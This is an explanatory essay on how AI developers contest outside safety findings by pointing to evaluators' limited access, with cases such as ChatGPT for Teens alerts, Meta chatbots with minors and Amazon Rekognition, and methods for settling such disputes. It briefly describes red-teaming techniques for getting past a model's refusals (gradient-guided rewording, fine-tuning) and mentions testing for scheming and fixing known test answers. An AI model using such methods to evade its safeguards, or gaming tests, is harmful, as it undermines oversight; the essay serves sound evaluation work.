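# How AI developers dispute outside safety findings by pointing to limited access, and how access can be arranged to settle the dispute

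## Outside testing and what developers know that testers do not

Outside testing is the examination of an AI system by people or organizations that are not part of the developer, the company that builds or runs the system. Regulators, customers and parents rely on it because they would otherwise have to take the developer's word. These outside evaluators nearly always know less about the system than the developer does, so when a result is unwelcome, the developer can answer, sometimes correctly, that the evaluator saw too little or tested the wrong thing.

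OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, with alerts to warn parents whose child seemed to be at risk. Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and media, ran more than 4,000 prompts through accounts in teenagers' names. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, its testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without setting off an alert, as Fried reported in *Not safe for kids* (2026). OpenAI replied in October that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company told Fried that linking the two accounts can take several hours.

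The testers did get alerts on some accounts, those with weeks of sensitive conversations. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, took this as a sign that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. But an account with weeks of history has also had weeks to finish linking to a parent's account, so this fits OpenAI's explanation just as well. The institute confirmed that its accounts were in the new teen mode, but that doesn't show that the parental links were complete. Leaving a fresh account idle for a day before the first worrying message would help tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI could tell them apart faster, since it presumably has a record of when each link went live.

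OpenAI's reply about linking is an access objection, meaning a reply that discounts a finding because the evaluator lacked the right system, settings, data, time or context. It rests on a factual claim that someone with the right records can check. More access would not settle other parts of the dispute. For example, Common Sense found that teenagers could easily get out of Study Hours, periods that a parent sets aside for ChatGPT to tutor instead of simply answering. OpenAI told Fried that the exit is deliberate. Both sides agree about what the product does but disagree about what a parental control is for.

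The dispute over age was partly about access and partly about how much harm is acceptable. Test accounts with an adult's birth date never switched to the teen mode, even after the user claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI answered that its system weighs several signals and can take up to two weeks. The dates of the tests can show whether the testers waited long enough, but not whether a self-declared 13-year-old should have to wait two weeks with weaker protections.

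### Who tests, and who invites them

Much outside testing requires no permission. Campaign groups, journalists and academics can open an ordinary account or pay to use the same programming interface as any customer. A medical team at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, on written case descriptions, as the hospital announced in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Commercial testers also do this kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Meta's contractors reportedly posed as teenagers to try high-risk prompts on rival chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

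Specialist evaluators more often work by arrangement with the developer, sometimes before a model's release. METR builds tasks that measure how much AI research a model can do on its own. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

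*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, gives the industry's fullest explanation of why a company would invite outsiders to look for faults. It lists three purposes. The first is confirmation, where outsiders check the developer's own work, for instance by re-running a test on which a model scored just below a danger threshold. In the second, which the Forum calls robustness assessment, they use their own methods to try to reach the same safety conclusion or disprove it. The third is supplementation, where they provide skills the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist's ability to spot dual-use risks.

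These jobs require different kinds of access. Re-running a test takes a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, while an evaluator using independent methods mainly needs time with a representative version of the model. The Forum itself says that supplementation serves more to extend the developer's team than to judge safety claims. A statement that "third parties tested this model" could refer to any of these, so readers need to know which before giving it weight.

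Developers who invite outside evaluators to test a model give them more information, but other researchers may still be unable to check the results. In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained that the wider research community could not corroborate the pre-release tests that METR, Apollo and others had run for Anthropic and OpenAI. They also noted that the UK institute had published results for five unnamed models. In such cases, everyone else has to trust the evaluator as well as the developer. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this kind of work, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

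A tester's independence can also be doubted, which is a separate issue from its access. Common Sense takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, and says it keeps full editorial control. If that funding had influenced the teen case, it would probably have softened the verdict, which was "unacceptable risk".

### Four kinds of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from security and software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added their own term, outside-the-box access. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a certain poison, and an evaluator wants to know how reliable that refusal is.

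An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. She can reword a request a few hundred times and count the refusals, but she cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, so she cannot predict what would happen if the developer changed the filter. Her result also depends on which wordings she thought of, since nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs.

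Grey-box access also gives the evaluator a limited view of the model's internals, commonly the probability it assigns to each possible next word. She might find that the refusal was only slightly more likely than an opening such as "Sure, here is how", which suggests that a modest change of wording would get the model to comply. She still would not know what in the network made the two openings so close in probability.

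White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while running), and train it further. A program can use the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, to calculate which alterations to the request push hardest towards a harmful answer, so the evaluator relies less on guesswork. She can also fine-tune the model (give it a little extra training) and see whether it produces the recipe. If it does after training that contained nothing about poisons, the model probably contained the knowledge already, even though it had refused to provide it. But testing the model alone gives her no information about the filters and account rules that surround it in the product, or about who is asking.

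Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The evaluator might read that the company's staff had already seen the refusal fail in one language and had added a filter to catch it. She would then know where to look, but she could not check whether the filter works because she cannot run anything. In Casper and colleagues' summary of techniques, outside-the-box access on its own does not permit even the simplest test that requires a query, so the four kinds of access do not form a ranking with this one at the top. It is most useful in combination with one of the others.

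Several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which has an interest in evaluators getting more access. But the access each technique needs is mostly an engineering question, and it is hard to dispute the paper's more modest conclusion that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

They also point out that limited access often makes a system look better than it is, which developers tend to leave out when they object to findings on access grounds. Black-box testing is unreliable at finding rare failures, and a developer that knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. A developer who says that limited access made a product look worse should therefore give a specific reason, such as the one OpenAI gave about account linking.

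### What only the developer knows

Such reasons draw on facts that are ordinary knowledge inside the company, such as which version of the model was tested. A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes, so an outsider's findings may describe a version that is no longer in use by the time they are published. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (OPB, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this objection to one health study, saying that it used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Outsiders can often confirm the version from the study itself, but they have to run new tests to check the corrections or else take the company's word for them.

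Outsiders have some ability to detect version changes themselves. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from psychological testing that infers a test-taker's traits from the pattern of answers to individual questions. They fitted it to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that it could detect a change of model behind an interface. An evaluator could use this to notice a switch in the middle of a study, but not to learn why the developer made it.

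The developer also knows which safeguards were active on a given account. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort messages by risk) and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers, and rolled it out gradually. Common Sense's second round of tests began on August 25, a week after the announcement, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's longer account of the work, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Two accounts that looked the same on screen could in principle have had different protections that week, so the institute checked whether accounts were enrolled.

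Testers have a larger gap in their knowledge of how people really use the product. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies. It also told 64% of the patients who only needed rest at home to do something more, such as book an appointment. In a statement to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI called the study's design "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company argued, as Medical Economics reported in more detail, that people use the product in a conversation with follow-up questions, while the researchers had asked for a single verdict from a single prompt. The researchers had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a system that errs on clean clinical descriptions is unlikely to do better on the patchy ones that patients write.

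Neither side has backed its argument with measurements. Follow-up questions might get a patient to supply missing details, and anyone with an account could test this by running the cases again as conversations. But only OpenAI can say what a typical health conversation looks like.

Developers also have the results of their own tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes using such tests to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards should ship with it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers publish only some of the results, so an outsider who finds a failure usually cannot tell whether it is new to the developer or whether the developer had already seen it, measured its frequency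 and judged it tolerable.

In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute published a list of things it could not find out about the new teen product, including how long an alert takes to reach a parent and how often the system fails to send one when it should. The October dispute over parental alerts centered on a closely related delay.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed description of those safeguards can help people get around them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive it, especially when a developer lends them a version with fewer protections than the public one. Training data and technical infrastructure are also trade secrets, and the Forum recommends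 sharing only the minimum that an assessment needs, but this leaves open who decides what the minimum is.

The records that would settle disputes about real use also raise the greatest privacy concerns. Medical Economics cited an estimate that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Only someone with the company's records could produce such a figure, and the users it counts are unlikely to want a stranger to read their conversations to verify it.

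Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a real danger but argue that it can be managed. One way is what they call de facto white-box access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on the model through an interface but not copy its weights. Secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality, which auditors in other industries already work under, can protect documents. Developers can also grant access in graded levels or bring evaluators inside the company. Casper and colleagues are more critical of the suggestion that deeper access is unnecessary. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It would also be hard to reconcile with an objection that an evaluator had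 seen only inputs and outputs.

Repeating a developer's full set of tests takes a great deal of computing and staff time, which is a harder problem to solve through engineering. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, even a careful repeat will not match the original results exactly. The Forum also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

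## Deciding what a finding shows when access was limited

Limited access invalidates some conclusions but barely affects others, so a dispute is easier to judge once the evaluator's claim is clear. Evaluators make five main kinds of claim about a safety failure: that it can happen at all (an existence claim), how often it happens in a stated population of uses (a rate claim), that it happens more in one case than in another, why it happens, and that it does not happen. The table illustrates these with invented claims about the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens.

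| Claim | Example | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An alert can fail to reach a linked parent | An ordinary account, plus proof of the version and settings |
| Rate | Alerts fail in 10% of worrying conversations | Black-box access, plus data on the conversations teenagers really have |
| Comparison | Alerts fail more often on new accounts than on old ones | Black-box access to both, under otherwise equal conditions |
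| Cause | Alerts fail because the system relies too much on an account's history | Black-box access to vary the history; internals or company records to learn why it matters |
| Absence | Alerts never fail once the accounts are linked | White-box access to search for failures, and outside-the-box access to know where to search |

An existence claim needs only one sound case. The developer can refute the claim by showing that the case was not what it seemed (for instance, because the link to the parent's account was not yet live), but not by showing that such cases are rare.

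### Confusing existence with rate

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users who had identified themselves as minors. Its testers had posed as 13- to 17-year-olds in hundreds of conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. Gizmodo quoted a Meta spokesman who called this use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over a 30-day period (Dataconomy, 2025).

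The *Journal* had made an existence claim, and Meta answered it with a rate. That rate is above zero, so if Meta was counting the kind of response the *Journal* described, it conceded the claim. The rate is also hard to interpret. At one response in 5,000, a teenager who gets 50 responses a day would see one about every three months on average, but such responses probably cluster among a small number of users, and only Meta can say how many teenagers are affected. One authentic transcript is enough to prove an existence claim, whatever the rate, and a letter from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) described an individual conversation with a tester posing as a 14-year-old. Meta later blocked sexual role-play with its main chatbot on minors' accounts, according to the copy of the *Journal*'s article in the AI Incident Database.

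Testers make the reverse mistake when they look for failures and then report how often they found them as if that rate described ordinary use. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. According to figures that infoDOCKET (2025) reproduced, the chatbots repeated the false stories 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and otherwise gave no answer. Axios' headline, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), was about chatbots in general, but the test covered only questions about stories already known to be false.

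In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a far lower figure when they sent 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked themes from Manchester and Bern to four chatbots. According to a summary by UTS (2025), only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In an earlier opinion article for Al Jazeera, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, Alyukov had criticised NewsGuard for keeping its prompts secret, for writing two-thirds of them to provoke falsehoods, and for counting answers that merely urged caution as disinformation. The last complaint is the most serious, because it would undermine even the existence claim in those cases. But the 5% comes from 13 prompts that the researchers chose, so it isn't the rate in ordinary use either. Both figures could be right, because the two studies used different prompts and scoring.

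### Comparison, cause and absence

Limited access distorts comparisons less than it distorts rates. If an evaluator sends a hiring tool the same application under a man's name and a woman's, any odd wording affects both scores and largely cancels out. A difference that affects only one side makes the comparison unreliable, as when Common Sense Media's older accounts had more time to finish linking to a parent.

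Evaluators usually need more than queries to support a claim about cause. They can show by experiment that changing the input changes the output, but not why the developer built a system that responds that way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts gave "reactions", such as the angry emoji, five times the weight of a like. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Outsiders could have noticed many angry posts in their feeds, but the public learned about the weighting only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

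In Meta's case, reporters later supplied some evidence of this kind. According to Common Dreams, Reuters described internal rules that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. These rules make it hard to attribute the *Journal*'s results entirely to accident, although explicit role-play goes further than the quoted words.

Claims that a system does not have a given failure need the most access. Developers make such claims at least as often as evaluators do, whenever they say that testing found no serious problem. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject the assumption that a system complies with a rule but can never confirm it. A tester who finds nothing can report what she tried, but to conclude that the failure does not happen, she needs a reason to think she would have found it if it existed.

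### Putting numbers on an objection

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, can help estimate how much an objection should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a product has a certain failure. A test detects the failure 80% of the time when it is there and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such products, 300 have the failure, and the test flags 240 of them, along with 35 of the 700 sound ones. So 240 of the 275 flagged products have the failure, and after a positive result the reader should put the chance at about 0.87.

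The developer objects that the evaluator may have tested an old version. Suppose this doubt raises the chance of a false alarm to 0.4. The test would then flag 280 sound products alongside the 240 faulty ones, and the probability that a flagged product is faulty would fall to about 0.46. The objection weakens the finding considerably, but the failure is still more likely than it was before the test. The doubt would have to raise the chance of a false alarm to 0.8 to make the result worthless, because the test would then flag sound and faulty products at the same rate.

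To justify 0.4, the reader would also have to believe there was almost an even chance (about 47%) that the evaluator had used the old version, even if that version certainly had the failure. If the old version might have been sound, the chance of a mix-up would have to be higher still. A log entry showing which version answered could settle the matter. The probability goes back to 0.87 if it was the current version, and to roughly the original 0.3 if it was the old one, or a little more if faults tend to persist between versions.

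By the same arithmetic, a clean result can be weak evidence of safety when access was limited. If a test that detects 80% of failures finds nothing, the chance of a failure drops from 0.3 to 0.08. If limited access has cut detection to 30%, the chance drops only to 0.24.

These numbers are invented, and people in a real dispute would disagree about all of them. But Cen and Alur judge an audit by its detection and false-alarm rates, and they note that neither rate has a meaning without assumptions about how the system produced the evidence. A developer who objects that access was limited is disputing those assumptions, so it is fair to ask the developer which rate the objection changes and by roughly how much.

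### What to infer from a developer's silence

Suppose the developer raises the version objection but publishes no records to support it. A developer with a faulty product has no records that would clear it, so it publishes none. If developers with sound products would publish such records 90% of the time, then 28 of the 280 sound products in the example would have no published records, along with all 240 faulty ones. The absence of records therefore raises the probability of a failure from 0.46 to about 0.90. If privacy or cost means that developers with sound products would publish only 45% of the time, 154 sound products would have no published records, and the probability would rise only to about 0.61.

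A company's silence is damning when it could easily have published the records, and much less so otherwise. It can easily release a log of version numbers without exposing anyone, but releasing transcripts of teenagers discussing self-harm could expose them. Someone who wants to draw a conclusion from a refusal should ask for the least sensitive record that would settle the point.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the extreme version of this reasoning in 1981. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) turned it into a simple game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent. The receiver guesses the number, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher. If every sender stayed silent and the numbers were equally likely, the receiver would guess 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 do better to reveal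 it. The remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, average 2, so the sender with a 3 reveals it too. The sender with a 2 then does the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until silence can only mean 1.

The predicted outcome did not happen reliably with real people. Among 324 participants, about 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 disclosed their number, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Silence worked in their favour, because receivers who heard nothing guessed too high. Over 45 rounds, behaviour reached the predicted outcome only when players learned the true number after every round. People who read about AI safety rarely get feedback like that. The experiment suggests they will trust a company's silence too much, though it involved small numbers and small stakes.

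Silence can also persist when everyone reasons perfectly. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the firm's future earnings. One of his answers, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that a sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Suppose that half the senders in the game above never see their number. If those who saw a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the average number among all silent senders is about 2.6. A sender with a 3 still gains by revealing it, but a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent.

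This fits AI companies well, since outsiders often don't know what a developer has measured. It could also explain the 45% in the earlier example, if only half of sound companies have the data and those that do publish it 90% of the time. A public list of the tests a developer runs would make this kind of hiding harder, but it might also discourage the developer from running them. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theory on sellers who avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand it, and on firms that withhold good news because releasing it would make later silence harder to explain.

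Cost is the other standard explanation for silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines it with Dye's idea by giving each firm a private cost of disclosure that outsiders cannot see. A firm discloses only if its value minus that cost is at least the value investors would assume if it stayed silent. Dye's model is the case where the cost is either zero or infinite. The paper also shows that a cost of disclosure need not keep any firm silent, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, investors think so badly of silent firms that even firms with poor news do better by disclosing. Developers who cite moderate costs as a reason for silence should therefore find it worth publishing when outsiders fear something severe.

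That result assumes that the market can lower its valuation of a firm by any amount. A regulator who can only allow or ban a product can't make such gradual adjustments. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses earlier work in which senders can sometimes withhold information without penalty when the audience chooses among a few options. A developer whose product will clearly stay on the market has little to gain from clearing up a doubt.

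Regulators can encourage companies to share data with auditors by changing who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to be "statistically significant" but doesn't say whether the auditor should presume that a tool complies. If the auditor does, the employer gains by handing over as little data as possible, since a lack of evidence leaves the presumption standing. Presuming noncompliance gives the employer a reason to provide evidence. That would be harsh on a company with good privacy reasons for withholding records, so it makes more sense where the company can give them to an auditor in confidence.

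### How selective access can bias honest research

Developers can also bias the research literature by granting selective access, meaning they choose who gets access, for which questions, and on what terms. This can happen even if every researcher is honest.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its example from heart medicine. Doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. Researchers disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years, while Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who measured heartbeats, and those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the US regulator's advisory panels. In 1989 a large trial found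 that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Morganroth had favoured measuring heartbeats before he worked with industry, so the companies had paid for more of the research that suited them without corrupting anyone.

Holman and Bruner then simulated 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher's method makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. They all update their beliefs rationally, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of whoever runs the most trials. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour the worse treatment. Even small amounts of this funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. An independent funder that rewarded productive researchers made things worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it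 supported more productive. Independent funding helped when the funder ignored the trials that the company had paid for.

For an AI company, early access to a model could do the work of money, since it lets some evaluators publish sooner and more often. In one respect the effect could be stronger than in the simulation, where unfunded researchers carry on with fewer trials. An AI researcher without access to a model's weights cannot do white-box work on it at all. But other assumptions fit badly:

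- The simulated company picks methods that flatter its product. Developers sometimes want harsh testers, because a fault is cheaper to fix before release.
- There is one company with one interest. AI developers compete, and some test their rivals' products.
- The treatments never change. AI models do, so a mistaken consensus about one of them may not matter for long, although a bad testing method can outlive the model.
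- The company can tell in advance which methods will suit it, which is easier with an established test than with an open-ended search for failures.

Selective access therefore gives a reason to check who got in, but is not in itself evidence of bias.

A developer can also influence opinion without affecting the research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's practice of promoting independent studies that happened to favour it. In the model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one, and policymakers who start out sceptical hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and, without altering any, shows the policymakers only those that suggest the new treatment is worse. Over a wide range of settings, the scientists learn that the new treatment is better while the policymakers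 become nearly certain that it is worse.

The propagandist relies on studies that point the wrong way by chance, so the size of each study matters a great deal. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, the treatment will work in fewer than half the patients in about 26% of studies. With 100 patients, this happens in about 13% of studies, and with 1,000, in fewer than one in a thousand. Policymakers also did better when the difference between the treatments was large and when they listened to more of the scientists. Adding scientists they did not listen to often made things worse, because it gave the propagandist more results to choose from. In a variant, a "fair" journalist who passed on one result for each side slowed but did not stop the policymakers' progress towards the truth. News reports that routinely pair a safety finding with the company's denial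 may have a similar effect.

AI testing differs from this model in ways that could make selective sharing either less or more misleading. Evaluators can automate their queries, so they can run large tests, which produce fewer flukes. However, misleading results about AI often come from testing the wrong version or using unusual settings rather than from chance, and sending 10,000 prompts to the wrong version does not correct that error. The simulated policymakers also take the propagandist's results at face value, which a sensible regulator would not. Campaign groups can share selectively too, by publicising only the failures. To guard against both kinds of selection, it helps to know how many evaluators asked for access, how many got it and how many published. The same figures would be useful for judging the research partnerships that social media platforms offer.

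### The case for black-box evidence

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access to the finished system, which an ordinary account provides, is the minimum that any auditor needs, and that other kinds of access cannot replace it. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only those things can spot bad practice but cannot say how the product behaves. Queries produce evidence about the specific system, much as a crash test does for a car.

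They list several practical advantages as well. Black-box testing reveals few trade secrets. Auditors can use it before release and on situations that have not yet come up, and they can repeat the test after the developer changes the architecture. It also suits AI better than it suits people. Staff who know about an audit of their hiring decisions can misreport what they would normally do, and gathering them for a test is expensive, whereas an auditor can query a model thousands of times.

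Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they write that the results "are guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. The guarantee fails if the test account's settings differ from a real user's or if the developer treats auditors differently, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation among the unsolved problems. They also accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or explain how to fix a fault.

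Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit but agree that queries are useful. Their examples mostly concern claims about why a behavior occurs or claims that it is absent. For instance, a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Black-box evidence is usually enough to show that a behavior exists, and to support many comparisons, provided the evaluator can prove which system she tested. In those cases, a developer who dismisses the finding because the evaluator never saw the weights has given no reason to doubt it.

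Claims about rates also require information about the people who use the system, which full access to the model's weights would not supply. In the New York hiring audits, Cen and Alur are not sure that an auditor would need more than queries, as long as she knows what the real applicants are like.

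## Checking the objection that the wrong system or settings were tested

Results from an ordinary account or interface apply to the system that answered the queries, and a developer can reply that it was the wrong one. The evaluator may have used a product the public doesn't use, a version the company has since replaced, or settings it advises against. She may also have given the model too little help with a task, or pushed it harder than any real user would. These claims are mostly factual, and the developer can usually check them by rerunning the test the way it considers right. It is therefore reasonable to ask for that result before giving the objection much weight.

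### The wrong product

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts tested how well AI models answer voters' questions. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, organised the test and built software that sent each question to five models at once: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The software reached the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programmers use to build a company's model into their own apps.

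The participants asked 26 questions and rated the 130 answers. By majority vote, they judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* None of the models produced the correct answer that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. GPT-4 was the most accurate by a wide margin, while more than 60% of the answers from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral were inaccurate.

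Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said using APIs made the analysis "meaningless". He wrote that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that the public would use Meta AI, the company's own chatbot. Meta had asked Meta AI the same questions, and most of its answers pointed users to information from state election authorities.

Roberts' objection is valid if the chatbot differs from the model in a way that changes the answers. It easily could, since a company can add standing instructions, web searches and filters. Proof News acknowledged in the article that chatbots might do better or worse than the APIs, so the test did not show how Meta AI answers voters. But the findings were about the models, and some web-based chatbots, such as Poe, used Llama 2, so a voter could have received a Llama 2 answer without knowing it. When Proof News asked what Meta told developers about election questions,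 Roberts pointed to a guide that does not mention elections.

The objection is stronger against another part of the article, which questioned whether the companies were keeping their election promises. OpenAI had promised to direct voters to the website CanIVote.org, and none of GPT-4's answers mentioned it. Google had promised to restrict election questions, but only in its Bard chatbot and its AI search results. Anthropic said its new pop-up for voters, which it announced after the test, would not appear through the API. An API answer with no referral is therefore poor evidence that a company broke a promise about a consumer product.

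Proof News published its questions, answers and ratings, so anyone could have settled the matter by typing the 26 questions into the chatbots. Meta did so with its own chatbot, but "the majority" of 26 answers could be 14 or 25, and an answer that links to an official website can still contain a mistake. Transcripts would show how good the answers were, and Meta could release them without exposing any user because it asked the questions itself.

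Later testers used consumer products directly. For *What's Up With ChatGPT?*, Proof News tested five of them with debunked election claims. For *AI and Elections*, the nonprofit States United Democracy Center used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections. Over two rounds of tests, the tools did not consistently direct people to their state's official election website. By varying the account's history, the testers also prepared for the possible objection from developers that answers depend on the user.

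Consumer products are harder to test automatically than APIs. But API results are becoming a worse guide to what voters see, because developers are adding more to their products. For example, *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that OpenAI announced ChatGPT would get voter information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, a change that a test of the model alone would miss.

### The wrong settings

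In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, by comparing photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). That was just over 5% of the 535 members (Biometric Update, *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*).

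Face-recognition software scores how alike two faces are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The ACLU had left the threshold at Rekognition's default of 80%, and Amazon replied that the ACLU should have set it higher.

Whether Amazon was right depends on which threshold police departments use, because the ACLU was concerned about police use. The ACLU pointed out that Amazon set the same 80% default for everyone without asking how they planned to use the software. Amazon's website also showed 80% in an example about verifying users by their faces, and a sheriff's department in Oregon was already using Rekognition to search arrest photos. None of this shows which threshold the police used, but a default is a sensible setting to test because many customers never change it. Amazon could have made a stronger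 case by showing that its police customers had changed it. The departments would know which threshold they used, and Amazon may have had records of their searches.

If the ACLU kept the scores from its test, it could count how many of the 28 false matches would have remained at the higher threshold Amazon preferred, without running the test again. It could not have measured how many more correct matches the higher threshold would have missed, because the test was designed to find only false matches.

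The number of false matches also depends on the size of the photo collection. Comparing 535 people with 25,000 photos takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so if each of the 28 had one false match, Rekognition erred about once in 480,000 comparisons. With ten times as many photos, it would falsely match about 42% of Congress at the same threshold, assuming every comparison carries the same independent risk of error. The 5% figure therefore describes one particular search, and a threshold adequate for a small collection may be too low for a large one.

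The ACLU also found that nearly 40% of the false matches (about 11 of 28) were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. If false matches fell on members at random, a share that large would happen only about 1.5% of the time. Amazon's point about the threshold does not explain this gap, though a higher threshold might have widened or narrowed it. The racial mix of the arrest photos might explain part of it, because the software is more likely to confuse faces that look alike. The ACLU could check this by repeating the search with a photo collection that had the same racial mix as Congress.

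Amazon also said that the police should use the technology only to "narrow the field", according to MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software*. This argument is about what officers do after a match, so no change of settings could resolve it. Snow worried that a false match could bias an officer before an encounter began. Several of the lawmakers Rekognition had misidentified wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the day the results came out. Some demanded a meeting, and others asked about sales to the police.

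Amazon raised different objections to an audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who reported error rates by skin type and sex. One was that they had tested face analysis, which estimates attributes such as a person's sex, rather than face recognition, which looks for the same person in other photos. Software could misjudge a woman's sex and still match her to the right photo, so an audit of face analysis cannot show how often police searches return false matches. It is still direct evidence about face analysis, and face recognition might make similar errors. Amazon could check by running both functions on the same faces and comparing the errors for each group.

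### An outdated version

Amazon also objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of Rekognition. Evaluators who test an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before its release, can expect the same objection.

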